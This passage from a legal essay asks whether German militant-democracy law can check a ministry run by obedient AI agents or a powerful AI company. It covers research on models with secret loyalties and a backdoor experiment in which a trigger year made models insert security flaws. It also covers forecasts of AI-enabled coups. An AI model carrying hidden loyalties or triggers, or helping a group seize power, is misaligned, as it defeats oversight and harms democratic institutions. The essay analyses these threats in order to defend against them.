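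No court has decided such a case. Loewenstein wrote about militant democracy long before AI, Ginsburg and Huq criticised it without discussing AI, and Rozenshtein and others who study AI in government do not discuss militant democracy. Applying its tools to the ministry is therefore a new inference from the legal texts.

### Party bans, eternity clauses and emergency powers

Replacing officers with machines does not show that the governing party wants to abolish the democratic order. The minister can say, perhaps truthfully, that the agents are faster and more consistent. The minister also leaves parliament alone, whereas Loewenstein was concerned with parties whose programme was to destroy it. In 1931, he told a conference of constitutional lawyers that the state must keep the machinery of parliament away from such parties (Huber 2025).

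If the minister told the agents to go easy on the governing party's donors and inspect the opposition's more often, the instruction would be evidence for banning the governing party. The Constitutional Court counted equal chances for all parties among the principles of the democratic order when it banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952. The evidence would be better than usual, because written instructions to machines leave more of a trace than hints to officers. The applicants would still have to show that the whole party was behind the instruction, and the governing majority could vote down an application in the Bundestag. Even after a ban, the agents would follow the old instructions until a new minister changed them.

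The eternity clause applies only to amendments, so the original case does not trigger it. It would apply if two thirds of both chambers voted to amend the constitution to abolish court review of automated decisions. The clause does not protect Article 19, which contains the right to challenge the state in court, but it does protect Article 20, which binds the executive to the law. Opponents could argue that Article 20 means little if nobody may check whether automated decisions are lawful. Even the court's lenient 1970 ruling on surveillance would help them, because it let parliament replace judges only with an independent and equally effective body. The court would probably strike down an amendment that put nothing in the judges' place.

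A ruling against the amendment would preserve court review, but the minister would still have the agents and keep writing their instructions. A careful minister would never propose the amendment, because the agents can work without it.

Emergency powers usually help the government, since the government decides when to use them. Article 91 of the Basic Law lets the federal government take command of a state's police if the free democratic basic order is in imminent danger and the state is unwilling or unable to fight the danger. The federal government must give up command if the Bundesrat demands it, but no federal government would use this power against its own ministry in the first place.

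The answer could be different if a state's interior minister did the same thing with the state's police. The federal government could then act against an incumbent without the incumbent's consent. But a change of staff would hardly count as an imminent danger. If the state's agents began arresting opposition politicians, the federal government would have a much better case.

### Officials' duties to the constitution

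Another of Loewenstein's tools, protecting the civil service and the armed forces from infiltration, comes much closer to addressing the problem. He meant it to stop extremists who might enter the service from outside or win over soldiers with propaganda. In the ministry, the change comes from the top, and the minister does not need to win anyone over.

Germany has made the loyalty of officials a constitutional duty. Under Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, the state must as a rule entrust the regular exercise of its sovereign powers to people in a public-law relationship of service and loyalty. The Bundestag's research service explains that the article reserves these powers for people whose legal position offers a special guarantee of reliability and the rule of law. Officials must also profess their support for the constitution and actively stand up for it. In a lecture on this duty, Masuch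 (2021) said that officials do not fulfill it if they behave correctly but remain cool and inwardly distant, because the state must be able to rely on them in a crisis. Officials can also breach the duty by failing to act.

In practice, governments have used the duty mainly against outsiders. In 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the state premiers agreed to keep extremists out of public service, and the authorities screened applicants on a large scale. Lower Saxony dismissed a language teacher, Dorothea Vogt, for her work in a legal communist party. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to nine that the dismissal violated her rights. But officials owe their loyalty to the constitution, not the government, so in principle the duty also applies when the threat comes from their own minister.

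Officials can act on that loyalty through their duty to object to unlawful orders, first to one superior and then to the next. If both insist, the official must comply but no longer bears responsibility, and can demand written confirmation of the order. Officials must still refuse if the order violates human dignity, or if they can see that carrying it out would be an offence. Soldiers have somewhat more freedom to refuse, because they need not obey an order that serves no official purpose. That would cover many orders given for a party's benefit.

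If each of the 5,000 officers had a 1 percent chance of objecting to the instruction about donors, the minister could expect about 50 objections. Most of those officers might still have to comply, but a committee of inquiry could later ask for the written confirmations.

Officials may show little courage in resisting a government. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union's *Beamtentum ersetzen durch Beamtenmut* argues that the German civil service attracts risk-averse people who are unlikely to endanger a secure job. It adds that the screening of the 1970s weeded out the people most willing to disobey. If this is right, a tool meant to protect democracy from extremists made officials less likely to resist an incumbent, and the check that the ministry loses is weaker than the legal texts suggest.

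But both duties end when the officers leave. The state can enforce them because officials have taken an oath and can lose their careers and pensions. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter 2026) makes a similar point about the United States, where the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it. By default, AI systems will not resist or leak, because their makers will design them to obey and to keep the government's secrets.

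German ministers swear to uphold the Basic Law, but the disciplinary proceedings that enforce officials' loyalty do not apply to them. Officials' duties would still bind any who enter the AI agents' instructions. If 20 officials remained, they would have to object to an unlawful instruction. But the minister could choose them, or hire a contractor whose employees are not officials.

### Testing machines for loyalty

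Germany could try to replace the officers' loyalty with a requirement for the AI agents. An infiltrated AI system would be one with a secret loyalty, meaning that it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing (Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*). Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this intentionally.

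Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by what activates them and what the model does in response. At one extreme, an enforcement agent might drop any case whose file contains a certain code. Another, at the opposite extreme, might decide for itself when and how it could help the minister's friends. The second agent would be harder to catch because testers could not look for a single trigger or forbidden act.

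The existing tests are not very reliable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, auditors tried to find a goal researchers had hidden in a model. Those with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while those who could only ask it questions failed. According to Kwon and colleagues, people can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that such questioning does not reveal.

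The ministry's agents would pass even a perfect test for secret loyalties, because they obey the minister openly. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* treats an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders as a separate danger from secret loyalties. The ministry would need a second test, modelled on the duty to object. Testers would give an agent a plainly unlawful instruction, such as the one about donors, and see whether it refuses and reports the instruction to someone outside the ministry.

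O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as open research questions, whether designers could make government AI automatically report abuses to the legislature or comply with court orders. Rozenshtein points out that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what "following the law" means. The problem is hard for people too, which is why German law sends an official's doubts up the hierarchy instead of letting each official decide.

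Unlike an official, an AI agent can object to an instruction without risking its career. But 5,000 copies of one model don't judge independently, so if the model misses what is wrong with an instruction, all the copies will probably miss it. And if the model wrongly refuses a lawful instruction, the whole ministry may stop working.

The most serious objection is that the executive would be testing models for bias in its own favour. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks US agencies have good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign state. They have no such reason to look for models that favour the president. The executive also awards the developers' contracts, decides on export licences for the chips they need and enforces antitrust law, so a developer may build in what the president wants without being asked. The access testers need to examine a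 model can also help someone manipulate it.

The foundation proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The evaluator would report its results to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Developers might welcome this, since a company that expects regular outside tests can truthfully tell an official that the tests would reveal a hidden loyalty.

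Germany's closest equivalent is the Federal Court of Audit, whose members are as independent as judges. But in a parliamentary system the government usually controls the majority in parliament, so an evaluator that took orders from parliament could be answering to the minister's party. One remedy would be to let a quarter of the Bundestag's members order a test, since the same share can already force a committee of inquiry.

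The evaluator would also need the agents' instructions and records, because the minister could change the instructions the day after a test. Suppose the agents normally inspect 5 percent of businesses each year, and the minister raises the rate to 6 percent for 10,000 businesses that support the opposition, adding 100 inspections to the usual 500. No single business could tell that it was one of the extra 100. An auditor who saw all the records would notice, since chance alone would produce an excess this large in only four or five years out of a million. The auditor would still have to rule out innocent explanations, for example that these businesses work in riskier industries.

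### What ordinary constitutional review can reach

A business that receives an order from the agents can challenge it in an administrative court without showing that democracy is in danger or getting a politician's approval. This is ordinary judicial review, not militant democracy, because it protects people from unlawful acts by any government, however democratic, and restricts nobody's political rights.

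The ministry would probably lose. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Choosing whether to close a business usually involves discretion. The minister could keep 50 officers to sign what the agents propose. The orders might then be lawful, although so few officers would have little time to disagree with any of them.

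Germany's Constitutional Court has already limited one kind of government AI. Since 2018, a law in the state of Hesse had let police link separate databases and search them together. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019. Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used theirs. Five people challenged the Hesse law and six challenged the Hamburg law, according to the court.

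On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Hesse and Hamburg laws violated the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over the use of their personal data. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the laws allowed the police to analyse unlimited amounts of data with almost any method, including self-learning AI, and so to build a profile of a person with one click. An innocent person could become a suspect because the software found a misleading connection.

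The court allowed automated analysis in principle, but held that such far-reaching methods require at least an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty, meaning that facts must already point to a particular threat. The two laws had let the police use these methods merely as a precaution against future crimes. Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse could keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

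In the ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court judged what the Hesse and Hamburg laws permitted, not only what the police were doing, so the states could not defend the laws by saying that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist yet. Applied to the ministry, this reasoning would let judges consider what the minister could tell the agents to do, without waiting for an abuse. The court also held that if a legislature lets the authorities fill in the detailed rules for such an analysis, it must make them document and publish those rules. A similar duty on the ministry would make it hard for a minister to tell the agents to favour the governing party's donors, because the instruction would have to be published.

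The ruling has not stopped the technology from spreading. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) notes that the court, as in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the security agencies' use of information, asked for repairs instead of rejecting the tool. A wave of new federal and state legislation followed. The GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists the later cases. The GFF is the civil liberties group that organised the original complaints, so it is not a neutral source. It challenged Hesse's revised law in June 2024 and a Bavarian law in July 2025, and both cases are pending. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had amended its law a few months earlier. The GFF also says that Bavaria's police used their system for at least a year without a legal basis, much as the ministry does in the thought experiment.

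The federal government wants similar powers. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) criticises bills that would extend automated analysis to two federal police forces without settling how humans are to control it or how people can defend themselves in court. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) objects that a bill on criminal procedure sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's approval. In July the Bundestag voted for a new Federal Police Act with provisions on live facial recognition and the use of AI (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The act won the required absolute majority only at the second attempt, on 25 September (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026).

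European law adds some limits. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, finds that such analysis tools regularly count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which requires record-keeping and human oversight for these systems.

All these rules concern how the state treats individuals. A majority in parliament could pass a careful statute that satisfied them all, and the minister would still have thousands of agents that never object. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, proposes a limit that does not depend on individual rights. The government has to answer to parliament, and it can't do that without understanding the software it uses. This is a good argument against systems that nobody in the ministry can explain. It is less useful against a minister who understands the agents well, since the governing majority may be satisfied with the minister's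 answers.

Courts also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. In June 2025 a Berlin court held in three interim decisions that the federal police had unlawfully turned away Somali asylum seekers at the Polish border. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, immediately announced that he would uphold his order to the police (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The decisions formally bound the government only in those three cases. Officers who thought the order unlawful could object, but would usually have to comply once their superiors confirmed it. AI agents would object only if someone had designed them to.

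### Whether "entirely" holds

The best argument that militant democracy cannot reach the ministry at all has four premises:

1. Each militant tool needs a trigger, namely a party's anti-democratic aims or behaviour, an amendment, an emergency, or a disloyal person in the state's service.
2. A government can gain power through AI without supplying any of these triggers.
3. Officials' duties are the only militant tool that would get in its way early on, and they end when the officials leave.
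4. The rules that still apply, such as those on data protection and administrative procedure, are not militant.

The second premise is true of the original case, though a minister who becomes careless or ambitious may provide a trigger later. The third is nearly true, since a few officials may remain. The fourth follows from the definition of militant democracy. It matters more to a scholar who wants to know whether the doctrine works than to a business that wants its closure order annulled.

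The best argument on the other side starts from Article 33(4), which applies to the replacement itself:

1. The Basic Law reserves the regular exercise of sovereign powers, as a rule, for people who owe the state loyalty.
2. This rule belongs to militant democracy, because it puts state power in the hands of people who must defend the constitution.
3. Replacing 5,000 officers with agents takes the power out of those hands, so it breaks the rule on the first day.
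4. Someone can take the breach to court.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Officials' loyalty duties count as militant even on Feisel's narrow definition, because they restrict officials' political rights. Article 33(4) itself only says who may exercise power, and one can read it as a rule for reliable administration. But separating it from the loyalty duties seems artificial, since those duties protect the state only if the people who owe them do the state's work.

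A 2012 case supports the fourth premise and helps with the third. A patient detained in a privatised psychiatric hospital in Hesse complained that private employees had forcibly locked him in his room. The Constitutional Court let him rely on Article 33(4) and held that saving money alone cannot justify an exception to the rule. But it upheld the arrangement, partly because public bodies still owned the hospital and controlled how it worked. If the same reasoning applied to machines, a minister who replaced 5,000 officers only to cut costs would probably lose. "Entirely" is therefore too strong, at least in Germany. But a minister who kept some officials in charge of the agents, and could show that the agents made fewer mistakes than the officers had, might well win.

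## Whether militant democracy can reach AI companies

The minister in the thought experiment would probably buy the AI agents from a company, which would then have some power over the ministry. Militant democracy's tools are mostly designed to stop enemies of democracy who want to take over the state by winning votes, amending the constitution or marching on parliament. A company can become powerful without doing any of this, by selling or withholding something a government needs.

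### Three kinds of company power

A state depends on a supplier when it cannot quickly replace what the supplier sells. The US Defense Department, for example, had six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Until the state can switch, the supplier can raise its price or refuse certain uses. Air forces have long depended on a few makers of jet engines in this way. The supplier's power shrinks when a rival offers a close substitute.

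A company can also gain power from AI that it keeps for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose AI can do their work may earn more by having it build the next model than by renting it to competitors. The next model then does the research better, and the company's lead grows. Stix and colleagues forecast that a company could gain power this way without outsiders noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

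Part of this forecast has come true. By late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and AI wrote most of their code. But no company has turned such a lead into political control.

Internal deployment could also weaken employees' ability to check the company's leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees supported Altman, but they could have used the same leverage against him. A walkout would do less harm to a company whose AI does the research.

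*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect such leads to matter more. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the combined effort would grow much faster than it does now. The paper forecasts that this would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth about five years of ordinary progress:

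0.5 years × 10 = 5 years.

Legislatures would struggle to keep up. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and at that pace thirty years' worth of new technology could arrive in the same time. The forecast's figures are only illustrative, and according to the paper, progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development.

Finally, a company or its owner could use AI to seize power outright. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups argues that coups have so far needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. One risk it describes is exclusive access, where the head of one company controls systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

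Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report, described several routes to seizing power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Plotters could subvert an existing army, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces. A company could help the plotters or the leader, but it would need its own forces to do without the state's.

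Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup. A private army able to defeat a state's would also need factories, which are hard to hide.

### What "enemy of democracy" could mean

A company with any of these powers may have no opinion about democracy. If an enemy is someone who wants to abolish democracy, the term covers a publisher with a revolutionary programme but not a company that is dangerous only because of what it owns. Defining an enemy instead as anyone who could overpower a democracy would cover that company, even if its owners are sincere democrats, but a government could then apply the term to almost any big business it disliked.

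Loewenstein's work partly supports the wider meaning, because he thought fascism was a technique and wanted to outlaw its parts. But he aimed those laws at movements he had already identified as enemies.

Some recent work on technology companies also focuses more on their power than on their aims. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* describes oligarchy as extreme wealth that its owners use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. Someone can be an oligarch in this sense without planning to abolish elections. Makris and Lubinski warn that a few platforms' control over data, attention and algorithms threatens the basic infrastructure of democratic government. They hold competition law partly responsible, which suggests improving that law rather than imposing bans.

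Some American legal scholars have brought militant democracy into the debate over social media. Supporters can argue that false and manipulative content damages elections, so a democracy may regulate platforms in self-defence even if this somewhat restricts free speech.

Feisel's narrow definition covers only restrictions on political rights, so it excludes a rule about how a platform ranks posts, which restricts a business. Supporters of this use of the term could reply that ranking posts is a form of speech, as the US Supreme Court indicated in 2024. But this reply makes the rules harder to defend, because the First Amendment protects speech. The debate also has little bearing on a company that keeps its strongest AI to itself.

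### The ban on COMPACT

One of Germany's militant-democracy laws applies to companies. Article 9 of the Basic Law prohibits associations that oppose the constitutional order, and the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Regelung des öffentlichen Vereinsrechts* (1964), or Associations Act, sets out how to ban them. If an association operates in more than one German state, the federal interior minister can ban it without first getting a court's approval, and normally confiscates its assets. Section 17 of the act covers companies, but mainly those that oppose the constitutional order or international understanding, or that break criminal laws protecting the state.

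In July 2024 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, used the act to ban COMPACT-Magazin GmbH, a limited company that published a far-right monthly with a circulation of 40,000 and a weekday news programme on YouTube. The ministry accused it of racism, antisemitism and hostility to the democratic system. The company sued, and the Federal Administrative Court suspended the ban in August and annulled it on 24 June 2025 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht 2025).

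The judges agreed with the ministry on most points. They held that the act covers publishers, because a ban targets the organisation behind a publication and not the publication itself. The organisation was a circle around the editor, Jürgen Elsässer. It had adopted the "remigration" plan of the Austrian activist Martin Sellner, which treats German citizens from immigrant families as second-class and would pressure those who do not assimilate to leave. The court held that the plan violates human dignity and the equal citizenship on which democracy depends. The circle also took the combative stance that a ban requires, because it ran rallies and campaigns to put its ideas into practice. Elsässer had openly said he wanted to overthrow the "regime".

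The ban failed because it was disproportionate. A ban is justified only if the hostile activities define the association as a whole, and the court held that COMPACT's did not. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's full judgment, *BVerwG 6 A 4.24* (2025), explains that judges must weigh the activities rather than count articles. When a statement has several plausible meanings, judges must choose one that free speech protects, and they could read most of the ministry's examples as exaggerated criticism of migration policy. The magazine also covered many other subjects, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Elsässer had moved from the left to the far right, and the judges thought he tended to follow topics that would sell.

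Verfassungsblog's *Ist das Presse oder kann das weg?* (2025) argues that the court could probably have upheld the Compact ban if it had built freedom of expression more consistently into the law on associations. DW's *German court lifts ban on far-right Compact magazine* (2025) notes that the ruling could affect the debate about banning the AfD. The Cologne court's 2026 decision on the AfD also depended on the party's overall character.

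### How the law would apply to an AI company

The Associations Act can allow a ban at an earlier stage than the rules for parties do. Germany's Federal Administrative Court confirmed that an association can be banned even if it poses no concrete danger and, unlike a party, even if it has no prospect of success. The court derived this from the constitution's commitment to militant democracy (*streitbare Demokratie*). A minister could therefore ban a hostile AI company while it was still small.

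But whether the law applies depends on a company's political agenda, not its power. The minister could ban a three-engineer start-up that had a serious plan to abolish elections, but could not ban the world's leading AI company if its owners only wanted to make money.

A large company with a hostile owner might also be safe if it sold coding and translation tools to millions of customers, because a court could find that the owner's political project did not define it. But press freedom weighed heavily in COMPACT's favour, and a company that built weapons or hacking tools could not rely on it as much.

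A company preparing a violent coup would be easier to ban, since the law against high treason is one of those that protect the state. But the police could arrest the plotters without a ban. If the authorities discovered the plot only after the company's AI was strong enough to resist the police, neither a ban nor an arrest warrant would help much.

Section 18 of the act also limits a ban on an association based abroad to its German branches or, if it has none, its activity in Germany. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the minister could close a company's Berlin office, but the company could keep running its models abroad.

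The Bundestag also wrote the act for groups. An association has to consist of several people or legal entities that have joined for a common purpose. In the COMPACT case, the court found such a group in the editor, his wife and several employees. An owner who replaced every employee with AI agents might not have an association to ban. If the owner worked through several companies, the owner and the companies might still count as an association, because companies are legal entities. Criminal law would apply to the owner in any case.

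### Private militias without people

Loewenstein's list included bans on party militias. Other laws against private armed forces, some much older, also describe groups of people. In 1886 the US Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that forbade "any body of men whatever", except official troops, to parade with arms without the governor's licence. Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who forms or commands an armed group without authority. One engineer with 10,000 armed drones is not a "body of men" or, in the ordinary sense, a group.

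Privately controlled drones defeat the purpose of these laws just as a militia does, because both can compete with the army. But German judges could not extend the criminal code to cover such drones, because the Basic Law forbids punishment by analogy. Parliament would have to amend the code.

Weapons law already closes much of this gap. Article 26(2) of the Basic Law requires the federal government's permission to manufacture, transport or market weapons designed for warfare, whether a person or a machine fires them. However, the companies with permission are the ones that supply the army, so a militia law for AI would also have to settle who may command the weapons after delivery and who may change their software.

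Offensive software is harder to control, because a model that finds security flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack. Germany's criminal code punishes people who make programs for the purpose of spying on data, but in 2009 the Constitutional Court held that it is not enough for a program to be suitable for this. A general-purpose AI model would normally be legal under that test. A company can also run thousands of copies of an offensive system in a data centre, out of public view, whereas the militias Loewenstein wrote about had to march in public to frighten their opponents.

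### What ordinary law can do

Competition law can reduce a state's dependence on one supplier by keeping rivals in business. It can also use triggers that are much easier to prove than hostile aims. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, identifies powerful platforms partly by whether they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. A user threshold misses internal deployment, because a model that only its developer uses has no customers to count.

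Licensing could cover internal deployment. Stix and colleagues compare AI with other dangerous industries, including work with biological agents, where rules restrict who can access hazardous material even inside the organisation that holds it. They also examined more than twenty laws and bills on AI in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include use within a company, and a few include it explicitly. But a regulator can only license systems it knows about, and the public knows very little about how AI companies use their own models.

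Campaign-finance rules can limit AI company owners' influence over the politicians who regulate them. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections. American law can't cap spending that is independent of the candidates, because the Supreme Court treats it as protected speech. A cap might affect whether a legislature passes a licensing law, but it would not make any AI system less powerful.

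Public ownership is the most far-reaching measure against a dangerous company because it transfers the company's AI from private owners to the state. But giving the state that AI could make a dangerous government worse.

None of these tools requires a finding that a company is hostile to democracy. They can therefore apply to companies with harmless intentions, which militant tools cannot, but this also means they are not militant democracy in the usual sense. A hardened term limit requires no such finding either, but it restricts a political right, whereas an AI licence, like a banking licence, restricts only how a company does business. Campaign-finance limits come closest to militant democracy because they restrict political activity to protect elections, but they apply to everyone, whether or not they support democracy.

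### Stronger powers and stronger incumbents

A government that can discipline an AI company can also use that power to help itself, as the COMPACT ban shows. The company had toured Germany under the slogan "The blue wave rolls", with a mobile stage on which AfD politicians campaigned. Faeser, a Social Democrat, closed the company less than seven weeks before the state elections in Saxony and Thuringia. The court accepted so much of her case that there is little reason to suspect her motives, but a minister who only wanted to silence a rival's supporters would have had the same power.

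In a harsher example from Russia, the authorities in 2003 arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. They pursued Yukos for unpaid taxes, and the state oil company Rosneft ended up with Yukos's main production unit. The Kremlin could point to a real problem, since a few businessmen had bought state assets cheaply in the 1990s and gained great political influence. The European Court of Human Rights found parts of the proceedings unfair but held that a political motive had not been proven. Whatever the motive, the case strengthened President Vladimir Putin by removing a rival source of power.

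The risk depends partly on whether the government may only stop a company's AI or may also take it over. If a regulator orders a company to switch off a dangerous system, nobody can use it, but if the government requisitions the system or nationalises the company, the incumbent gains the capabilities that made the company dangerous. Even a power to stop AI can be abused, because a government can offer to leave a company alone in return for favours.

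Cooperation between companies and the government has a similar problem. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. This would make it harder for a company to gain power in secret. But it could also give the company and the incumbent a shared interest in keeping everyone else, including the opposition, uninformed.

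### Who should hold the powers

One reply is to give the powers to an independent regulator, but it stays independent only as long as the government cannot replace its leaders. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, although the statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Companies can also capture an AI regulator, because it needs engineers whom the companies it supervises would pay far more, and some of its staff will hope to work for those companies later.

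Another reply is to require a court's approval before the government acts. Section 16 of Germany's Associations Act already does this for trade unions and employers' associations. A ban on them takes effect only after a court confirms it. The same rule for companies would have kept COMPACT open while the judges decided. Courts are usually harder to capture than ministries, though Hungary's government captured its courts.

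Courts are also slow. The COMPACT case took just over eleven months from the ban to the final judgment. If technology advanced ten times as fast, that would be more than nine years of progress at today's pace. Section 16 lets the court issue interim orders, but the judges would have to rely on technical evidence from the ministry or the company, and both have an interest in the result.

Stix and colleagues propose that each company have a team to monitor its internal use of AI and a board to oversee decisions about that use. A government would find it hard to pack these bodies with its supporters, but the company's owners would not. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

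The powers could also be spread across borders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain among democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. No single government or company could then easily take control of everything. But more people would have access to systems that can help design weapons, a danger the paper also discusses. Companies that profit from keeping their best AI to themselves are also unlikely to share it voluntarily, so some authority would need the power to make them.
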